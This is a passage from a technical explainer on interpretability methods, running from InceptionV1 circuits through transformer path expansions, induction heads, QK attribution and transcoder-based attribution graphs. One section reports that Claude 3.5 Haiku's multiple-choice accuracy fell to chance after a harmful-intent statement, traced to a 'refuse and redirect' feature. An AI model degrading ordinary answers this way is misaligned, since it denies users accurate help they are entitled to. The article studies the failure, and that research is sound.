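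Summit, Cross-Layer Attribution and Granular Concept Circuits all favour excitatory connections. Summit keeps the largest contribution, Cross-Layer Attribution keeps the highest signed score, and Kwon's sensitivity score in Granular Concept Circuits sets negative effects to zero. These methods would probably miss the inhibition from opposing curves that seems to remove the echoes in the curve detectors. Hamblin and colleagues used absolute values, which keep strong inhibitory connections. In AlexNet, they found a circle detector inhibited by right-angled corners and could isolate the kernels responsible. Without these kernels, the detector might also respond to squares.

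### Circuits that change with the examples

These methods depend on example images, so replacing a few photographs of crocodiles with equally good ones can change the crocodile circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) introduces a method that keeps only the stable part of a circuit. The method repeats the selection 1,000 times, each time leaving out about 60% of the images at random, and keeps a channel only if it is selected in more than 95% of the runs. With these settings, it can be proved with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one image would not change the decision to keep a channel.

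In a test on the image classifier ResNet-101, all channels outside a class's circuit were set to zero, and the network then classified images of that class. Circuits found by ordinary selection reached at most 83% accuracy, with 70% of the channels kept. The stable circuits reached 95% with 34%. The complete network scored only 78%, which suggests a problem with the measure. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. Some of the improvement may come from removing channels that support other classes.

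For digital watches, the channels that failed the stability test responded mostly to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard these channels as spurious and count their removal as an improvement. Removing them makes sense if the aim is to isolate the concept of a watch. But if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, as it may use hands to recognise tench, a circuit without these channels leaves out part of how the network recognises watches.

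## What transformers changed

In December 2021, Olah and new colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began publishing work that aimed to extend the circuits project from InceptionV1 to language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for these models. InceptionV1 passes its signal from each layer to the next through fixed weights, whereas in a transformer any layer can feed any later one, and the connections between different parts of the text depend on the text.

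The two projects are closely related. Olah is the only one of the framework's 25 authors who also wrote *Zoom In*, but its acknowledgements list thanks to Goh, Cammarata and Voss, who all co-wrote InceptionV1 articles. Shan Carter, who also co-wrote *Zoom In*, later joined Olah on *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes Anthropic's attribution graphs for language models. The framework and *Circuit Tracing* both belong to the Transformer Circuits Thread, and Anthropic states on the series' home page that its work on transformers "builds heavily on the original Circuits thread on Distill", the online journal that published the InceptionV1 articles.

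Path-based attribution in transformers had other influences too. Elhage and colleagues write that most of their mathematical observations were not new and that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same sum over paths. Activation patching, which many researchers use to find circuits in language models, has a separate history.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The same word can be split differently depending on where it appears. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front may be one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". At each position, the model predicts the next token.

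The model first uses an embedding matrix to convert each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

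Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately, rather like a 1x1 convolution in InceptionV1. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of input weights, applies a nonlinear function to get its neurons' activations, and multiplies these by a matrix of output weights. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from earlier positions to later ones.

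Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum of separate contributions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. Tracing one step back from the output therefore reaches every layer at once.

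### Connections between distant layers

InceptionV1's twelve main layers form a chain with eleven links, which researchers could work through in order. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Each layer can feed every later layer directly, which gives 4,560 connected pairs if we count each layer as a single unit.

Labelling the contents of the stream along the way doesn't help much either. In InceptionV1, the ReLU acts on each channel separately, which encourages features to align with channels. No such function acts on the residual stream, so one could rotate all its vectors, rotate the weights that read and write them to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything. The stream is also crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions,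 so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension.

Elhage and colleagues therefore skip the stream and connect the layers directly. Suppose a neuron in an early layer writes to the stream along the direction (1, 2) and a neuron in a later layer reads it with the weights (3, −1). The effective connection between them is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, and if the early neuron has an activation of 4, it contributes 4 to the later neuron's preactivation. For two whole layers, these virtual weights are the product of two matrices,

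$$W_{\text{virtual}} = W_I^{\text{later}}\, W_O^{\text{earlier}}$$

where $W_O$ contains the earlier layer's output weights and $W_I$ the later layer's input weights.

Virtual weights, like the expanded weights in InceptionV1, are products of weight matrices, but they pass through no neurons, so there are no ReLUs to ignore. The contribution of 4 in this example is exact except for layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each layer. The scale depends on the text, and researchers usually record it on one prompt and hold it constant.

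However, a virtual weight describes only the direct connection, and layers in between can change the effect. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which may delete information from the stream. If such a neuron reads what the early neuron wrote and adds its negative, the early neuron contributes 4 directly and −4 through the deleting neuron. The virtual weight is still 1, but the early neuron's total effect is zero. Influence can cancel in transformers as it does in InceptionV1, although here the two contributions are visible separately.

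### Where to attend and what to copy

Virtual weights are enough only when the source and the target are at the same position in the text. Information moves between positions through attention heads. A head is usually described by four matrices, called query, key, value and output. Elhage and colleagues group them into two pairs, each with a separate function.

The query-key circuit, or QK circuit, decides where the head attends. For a position *q* that receives information and a position *k* that might supply it, the head computes an attention score

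$$s(q,k) = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

where *x* is the residual stream, and I leave out a constant scaling factor. Softmax converts the scores for all available positions into an attention pattern *A*, whose entries for each receiving position are positive and add up to one.

The output-value circuit, or OV circuit, determines what the head copies. It multiplies the stream at each source position by a single matrix, and the head adds up the results in proportion to the attention:

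$$h(x)_q = \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

All of a head's nonlinearity is in its attention pattern, *A*. Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model twice, once to record the attention patterns and once with those patterns held fixed, so that every head in the second run is a linear function of the residual stream. This method, called frozen attention, treats attention patterns the way the path sums for InceptionV1 treat ReLU gates, except that attention weights can take any value between zero and one instead of just on or off.

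Separating the two circuits also explains some of the model's mistakes. Suppose a head attends from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep", and raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output depends only on the source token, "keep", so it is the same in both cases. A head that helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of one-layer models.

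### Two layers written as a sum of paths

To keep the algebra simple, Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers without MLP layers. With frozen attention, a model with two attention layers is a product of four factors: the embedding, the first layer, the second layer and the unembedding. Each attention layer passes on the stream unchanged and adds the output of its heads:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

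Here *T* maps the tokens to the logits, $W_E$ is the embedding, $W_U$ is the unembedding, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ run over the heads of the first and second layers. The symbol ⊗ combines two operations. The matrix on its left moves information between positions and the matrix on its right changes the vector at each position. Id is the identity, which leaves things as they are. Multiplying out the brackets gives

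$$\begin{aligned} T ={}& \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \\ &+ \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{both layers}} A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big) \\ &+ \sum_{h_1,\,h_2} \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big) \end{aligned}$$

Every term is now a complete path from a token to the logits.

| Term | Name | Paths with 12 heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Direct path | 1 |
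| Second line | Individual heads, or full OV circuits | 24 |
| Third line | Virtual attention heads | 144 |

The direct path stays at one position, so it can only use the current token to predict the next one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". An individual head brings in one earlier token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, its matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ has about 2.5 billion entries, one for the effect of each possible source token on each possible prediction. A virtual attention head consists of two heads in sequence. If both attend to the previous token, the product of their patterns attends two tokens back.

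The number of paths again grows exponentially with depth. Eighteen attention layers with twelve heads each would have 13¹⁸ paths, or about 10²⁰. Elhage and colleagues checked whether the longer paths matter by running their two-layer model repeatedly with frozen attention patterns. In the first run they saved the heads' outputs but kept them out of the residual stream, and in each later run they replaced the heads' outputs with those saved from the run before. This limits how many heads a path can pass through. The virtual heads added little to the model's performance, and the individual heads of the second layer mattered most. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to be more important in larger models.

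### Attention scores have paths too

The expansion of the logits takes the attention patterns as given, but Elhage and colleagues also expanded the scores behind them. In the second layer, the stream at each position is the token's embedding *e* plus the outputs $o^h$ of the first-layer heads, so the score is

$$s(q,k) = \Big(e_q + \sum_h o_q^h\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(e_k + \sum_h o_k^h\Big)$$

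Multiplying out the attention score gives a sum of products, each combining a term from the receiving position with a term from the source position. A first-layer head can affect the query side, which is called Q-composition, or the key side, which is called K-composition. In V-composition, a later head copies what an earlier one wrote, and the two together act as a virtual head.

The team found a simple algorithm in these products. For example, a language model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally".

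1. At the word "Sally", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes to the stream that this token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", a second-layer head gives a high score to positions whose previous token matches the current one. It therefore attends to "Sally".
3. The head's OV circuit copies what it finds there and raises the logit of "Sally".

Elhage and colleagues call the second-layer head an induction head. Anthropic's July 2025 *Circuits Updates* restates the mechanism in terms of features. The previous-token head turns a feature X into "the previous token was X", and the induction head turns X into "say X".

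The strongest test used sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless for such text, but the induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. The weights of all the model's induction heads also had the mathematical signature of matching on the QK side and copying on the OV side.

The team later found that an error in its software had hidden some of the connections between heads. In the corrected results, two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens instead of only the previous one. The original account was therefore slightly too simple, but the main mechanism remained unchanged.

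### Why MLP layers remained an obstacle

MLP layers contain about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues call their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness. They add that they could explain less than the remaining third of the parameters, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers.

The inputs to an MLP neuron are not the difficulty. In a one-layer transformer with frozen attention, the preactivations at position *q* are

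$$z_q = W_I W_E\, t_q + \sum_h \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}^h\, W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_k$$

where $t_k$ stands for the token at position *k*. This looks much like the formula for a convolutional unit. A curve detector has a separate set of weights for each relative position in its window, and an MLP neuron has one set for its own position and another for each attention head. Elhage and colleagues show that any convolution can be written in this form, using heads that always attend to a fixed relative position. Attention is more flexible, since a head can attend to something like the previous verb, wherever it is.

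The output side is simple for the last MLP layer because its neurons affect the logits through fixed weights. The analysis is harder when one MLP layer feeds another. Each neuron applies the nonlinear function GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so one can't multiply the weights through the layer as one can through a frozen head. Elhage and colleagues proposed working neuron by neuron, as in InceptionV1.

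That plan depends on neurons with recognisable meanings, and the researchers found few. The main exception was a group about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The researchers suspected superposition, and by 2023 Olah could cite independent evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic. One could still freeze each neuron's behaviour on a prompt and trace paths through the model, but nobody could label most of the neurons on those paths. Later work replaced the MLP neurons with features from transcoders, networks trained to imitate the MLP layers using units that are easier to interpret.

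### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues adopted frozen attention for their attribution graphs so that the connections between features would be linear on a given prompt. When they traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph showed direct connections from features for "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", meaning that the model said "Sally" because the word appeared earlier in the text. The graph did not show why the heads had attended to that word rather than to "visiting" or "sad".

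An invented example shows how much can be left out. Suppose an induction head at the second "Aunt" gives "Sally" a score of 4 and two other tokens a score of 1 each. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. If full attention to "Sally" would add 5 to its logit, the head adds 0.91 × 5, or about 4.5.

Now suppose that 3 of the 4 points come from the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". If we erase the first "Aunt", all three tokens score 1, attention to "Sally" falls to a third, and the head adds only 1.7. The first "Aunt" was responsible for 2.8 of the 4.5, but it gets no credit when attention is frozen, because it affects the head's output only through the attention pattern.

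Unfreezing the pattern and taking gradients isn't reliable. If the score for "Sally" were 10 instead of 4, the head would give it more than 99.9% of its attention, and a slight change in the score would have almost no effect. The gradient would be close to zero even though the match was essential. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that induction heads could mislead gradient-based attribution in this way.

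Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could be seen as "a kind of regression", because the older analysis of small models explained induction and their graph does not. They found the same problem in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph connected the answer "B" to the letter B in the options, but left out the step in which the model identified 1945 as the correct year. They consider the graphs essentially useless for many prompts of this kind.

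### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by expanding the attention scores again, with features in place of the first-layer heads. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe the residual stream as a sum of a small number of active features. If feature *i* has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the score becomes

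$$s(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i(q)\, a_j(k)\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

The error terms cover the part of the stream that the features do not reproduce. Each of the other terms belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. If the two features have activations of 2 and 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. This is still activation times weight, but with two activations instead of one, so the pair adds nothing if either feature is absent. The lists of terms are also much longer, since with 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions.

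A researcher also has to find out which heads to examine. For a connection from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* one layer later, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head carried:

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^h\, v_s\big)\, A_{qk}^h$$

These numbers are called head loadings. Several heads in the same layer can share a connection, but because there are features at every layer, no connection can run through a chain of heads in successive layers. This avoids the exponential number of paths between distant layers. However, unlike with transcoders, connections through MLP layers are not linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question.

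On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the final position. Their attention scores came partly from a general preference for names and partly from features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated when the first ones stopped attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

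The method also traced the earlier step, in which information about "Aunt" reaches "Sally". The heads involved respond to a first name on the query side and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side, which is more specific than always attending to the previous token. With "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches led the model to "Sue": one between "Mary" and a feature for the token after "Mary", as in the small models, and one between features for the names of aunts and uncles.

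An answer can depend more on which attention heads carry a feature than on the feature itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers traced back to fairly generic features at the word "banana", and the differences between these features didn't explain the different answers. But different heads carried the features in each case. A match between "banana" and "yellow" increased the attention of one group of heads, which led to "Yes", and a mismatch between "banana" and "red" increased the attention of another, which led to "No". Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that adds up the contributions of all heads would not show which heads carried the features.

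QK attribution explains a head's attention scores before softmax, but not the attention that results. Softmax normalizes the scores across positions, so a head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. The method computes these negative contributions, but a researcher has to look for them by hand. It also leaves out the effect of word order on attention, which should matter when a text mentions several aunts. For the question about the war, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads selected the option with an active "correct answer" feature, but error terms hid much of how the model had computed that feature.

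Other researchers have approached the same question differently. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals from earlier parts of the model that cause a head to attend to a specific token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space of queries and keys into interpretable parts and calculates how much each adds to the attention scores in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

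### A case where attention was the explanation

Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates* applies QK attribution to a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent preceded each question. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, whereas a model that deliberately gave wrong answers would score near zero.

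The model still seemed to represent the right answer, since its "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one in about 93% of cases. But the heads that normally select the correct option no longer attended to it reliably, so the error had to arise before or during attention, not in a later step that reversed the answer.

The QK attributions showed two opposing influences on these heads. As usual, "correct answer" on the key side still matched a feature on the query side for needing a multiple-choice answer. But features that detect harm, on the key side, interacted negatively with a query-side feature that the team calls "refuse and redirect". In one typical head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for randomly chosen pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with "correct answer".

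Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

The key side of the explanation has weaker support. If harm features on the correct option push attention away, suppressing them there should also restore the answer, but it did not consistently. Strengthening them on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%. The team suggests that the model may detect harm through many features and layers, and that error terms may contain part of the mechanism.

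The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. The team doesn't know whether the later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

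## Attribution graphs between learned features

Even with attention frozen, MLP layers are hard to trace through. Suppose a researcher has found a meaningful direction in an MLP layer's input and another in its output, and wants to know how much the first contributed to the second. A gradient measures this for one text, but it changes on another text because the neurons are in different states.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature on one text. A researcher would also want to know whether English surnames activate the later feature, and whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating it. The researcher can't learn either from a gradient on a single text. To get answers that hold for every text, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP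 layer with a transcoder, which other researchers had proposed but not explored.

### How a transcoder bridges an MLP layer

A transcoder takes the same input *x* as the MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more hidden units, and only a few of them are active at a time:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

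The hidden units are the features, and *z* contains their activations. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises errors in the imitation and the second penalises the sum of the activations, which keeps most features at zero.

Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines what the feature responds to in the residual stream. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the stream, in proportion to its activation. If features *s* and *t* belong to the transcoders of an earlier and a later layer, *s* directly contributes

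$$a_s \left( f_s^{\text{dec}} \cdot f_t^{\text{enc}} \right)$$

to the preactivation of *t* at the same position. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is the same for every text. It is a virtual weight like the ones between neurons of different MLP layers, except that the units at both ends usually have a recognisable meaning.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) developed the same approach. It argues that a transcoder is easier to trace than an MLP layer, even though both have a nonlinear function between two sets of weights, because the transcoder's nonlinearity acts on units that a researcher can interpret. The researcher can stop at such a unit, label it and continue tracing from there. InceptionV1's own units were mostly interpretable, but in a language model researchers have to train such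 units first.

Dunefsky's team checked whether people could interpret the features. They mixed 50 random transcoder features from the language model Pythia-410M with 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, and judged each one without knowing which method produced it. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The samples are too small to rank the two methods, but transcoder features don't seem harder to interpret.

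The fixed weights can also be used, without example texts, to work out what a feature detects. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate it directly. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it detects mainly Polish surnames.

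Dunefsky and colleagues traced a feature back over several layers by finding its largest contributors, discarding the rest and repeating the step for each contributor they kept. Ge and colleagues instead used a single backward pass through GPT-2 Small and stopped the gradient at every feature whose attribution fell below a threshold. Paths through those features therefore added nothing to the attribution of earlier features.

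One example is a feature that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for opening brackets contributed 103% of the first feature's activation at the "2" and 314% at the "3". The share is larger at the "3" because an inner bracket has closed by then, and a feature for closing brackets subtracts much of what the opening brackets add. On average, 84% of the opening brackets' contribution arrived through a single attention head.

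### One feature for many layers

In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Layer normalisation scales it back down before each layer, so anything an early layer wrote becomes relatively weaker unless later layers repeat it. When each layer has its own transcoder, every repetition is a separate feature. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven features that all represented Copenhagen for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

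To shorten such paths, they used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the stream at one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The estimated output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over the features of every layer up to it:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

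JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. The graph now had first-layer features that wrote directly to later layers, instead of seven Copenhagen features in a row. For a prompt with an analogy about capitals, the average path from a token to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

In the per-layer version of the Copenhagen graph, features for Copenhagen activated features for Denmark, and the two groups then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph has a shorter path that omits this exchange. If the original model works this way, the per-layer graph describes it better.

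Ameisen's team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million for a small 18-layer research model. In the largest versions, an average of 235 features were active per token for Haiku and 88 for the smaller model. The team estimated that training 2 million features for an open 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

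### The replacement model

A replacement model is the original model with transcoder features in place of its MLP neurons and its attention layers unchanged. The 18-layer model's replacement, which has 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability research, still quotes this figure.

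Ameisen's team measured this figure only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it does not measure agreement on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. Errors also accumulate, because a feature in a late layer receives a residual stream that the imperfect earlier layers have already altered, and the transcoder was not trained on such streams.

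A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model for each prompt. They froze the attention patterns and layer normalisation factors at the original model's values, and added an error term at every layer and position for the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed. If an MLP output is 10 and the features contribute 7, the error term is 3.

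The local replacement model matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it does so because the error terms add back whatever the features fail to capture. A model built with a badly trained transcoder would match just as exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The purpose of the match is to give the tracing a complete account to work from, in which the only remaining nonlinearities are those of the features.

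### From an edge to a sum over paths

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. A feature that is active at two positions has two nodes. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

This is the one-step formula from InceptionV1, activation times weight. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is harder to calculate, since the source may write to the stream at several layers, and its signal may travel to the target's position through attention heads:

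$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(f_t^{\text{enc}}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; f_s^{\text{dec},\,\ell}$$

Each term in the sum, read from right to left, starts with the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries this vector to the target's layer and position, where the target's encoder vector reads the result. The sum covers every layer at which the source writes before the target reads.

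$J_\ell$ is a Jacobian, the matrix version of a gradient. With everything nonlinear frozen, we can expand it into a sum over paths *p*:

$$J_{\ell} = \sum_{p} \pi_{p,n} \cdots \pi_{p,2}\, \pi_{p,1}, \qquad \pi_{p,i} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Id} & \text{residual step} \\ A^{h}_{qk}\, W_{OV}^{h} & \text{step through head } h \end{cases}$$

At each layer, the signal either stays in the stream unchanged or passes through a head from position *k* to position *q*. In the second case, the head transforms it and multiplies it by the attention weight. (The formula leaves out the constant factors from layer normalisation.)

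For example, suppose the source is at the first of two tokens, the target is at the second, and two attention layers lie between them. The residual stream is a single number, and each layer has one head that copies what it attends to without changing it. In layer 1, the second token attends to the first with weight 0.5 and to itself with weight 0.5. In layer 2, these weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The first token can attend only to itself.

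| First layer | Second layer | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the stream | Head copies it to the second token | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Head copies it to the second token | Stays in the stream | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Head copies it to the second token | Head copies it there again | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Head copies it back to the first token | Head copies it to the second token | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Total | | 2.2 |

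If the source writes 1 for each unit of activation and the target reads the stream with a weight of 0.5, then $w_{s \to t}$ is 1 × 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.1. A source with an activation of 10 therefore contributes 11 to the target's preactivation.

In practice nobody lists these paths. One backward pass from the target, with gradients blocked at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors, gives the weights of all its incoming edges. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that researchers previously found each feature's effect by setting features to zero one at a time, which required a separate run for each, or by using faster but less accurate gradient estimates.

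The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t} = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Ameisen and colleagues correctly say in words that a target's preactivation is the sum of the contributions $A_{s \to t}$ from its sources, but their formula sums $w_{s \to t}$ instead. This is a slip, because they define $w_{s \to t}$ as the change in the target's preactivation per unit of source activation. If two sources have activations of 2 and 10 and weights of 1 and 0.5, their contributions add up to 2 + 5 = 7. The weights add up to 1.5 however active the sources are, so their sum can't be the preactivation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that also accepts images, defines the weight in the same way.

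A feature may also have a bias, which adds a constant to the sum. The equations in *Circuit Tracing* have no biases, but *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) includes them in both the encoder and the decoder.

### Beside the InceptionV1 formula

The contribution of a distant unit in InceptionV1 and an edge in an attribution graph have the same overall form:

$$\text{InceptionV1:} \quad C_{s \to T} = a_s \sum_{\pi} \;\prod_{e \in \pi} w_e \prod_{u \in \pi} g_u$$

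$$\text{Attribution graph:} \quad A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} \sum_{p} \left(f_t^{\text{enc}}\right)^{\top} \pi_{p,n} \cdots \pi_{p,1}\; f_s^{\text{dec},\,\ell}$$

Each attribution from one feature to another is the source feature's activation times a sum over paths. Each path contributes a product of fixed weights and factors that the researcher records while the network processes the input. The recorded factors are gates in InceptionV1, and attention weights and normalisation factors in a transformer. Neither formula explains why these factors have the values they do.

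A path in InceptionV1 runs through the units between source and target and crosses a gate at each one, whereas an edge in an attribution graph runs only through attention heads and the residual stream. The edge ends when the signal enters a feature, so longer routes are chains of edges with a labelled feature between each edge and the next. The gates are at the nodes, and they are all open because the graph contains only active features.

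Suppose a chain runs from *s* through feature *F* to *t*, where *s* contributes 6 to *F* and *F* contributes 3 to *t*. If *F* has no other input, its activation is 6, so the weight from *F* to *t* is 3 / 6 = 0.5. The contribution of *s* to *t* through *F* is therefore 6 × 0.5 = 3. Multiplying the two edges would give 18, which is wrong because it counts *F*'s activation twice.

A more important difference is that the InceptionV1 sum exactly describes the network's own computation on an image, while the edges of an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model, which researchers partly built. The original model could compute the same activations in a different way.

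### How the model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym. Because "DAG" is a single token, the model has to combine the initials of three words before it produces any of them.

The graph contains three main paths, one for each word. Features active on "Digital" excite features at the end of the prompt that promote a token with D as its first letter. Features on "Analytics" do the same for A as the second letter, and features on "Group" for G as the third. Some features combine the first two letters and promote tokens that begin with "DA". Together, these letter features excite features that promote "DAG", which raise the logit of the correct token.

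Attention heads carry the signal from each of the three words to the end of the prompt, where features amplify it. The words also have direct edges to the output, along which only attention heads carry the signal. Other features represent being inside an acronym, or just after an N at the start of one. These also raise the logit, presumably because the model must recognise that it should continue an acronym and that the N is already there.

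A one-step attribution from the output would give much of the credit to the "DAG" features without showing where the letters came from. The longer paths show the model assembling the token letter by letter. But they don't show why the heads attend to the right words, because the attention patterns are frozen. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen's team suspects that it acts mainly by changing where the heads attend.

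This description simplifies the graph. Three features respond to "Digital", each most strongly to different capitalisation or contexts, but for this prompt only the word's first letter, D, matters. The team grouped such features by hand into "supernodes", and found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has since automated the grouping with a language model and tested it on 15 existing graphs from one model. The method ignores where features occur in the prompt and how they connect, which a person would normally consider.

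The attribution graph for a simpler prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of several sports. The other starts at the name and leads to features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Negative edges are essential to this explanation because the first path alone supports both answers.

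### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, counting indirect routes. First, they take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1:

$$M_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

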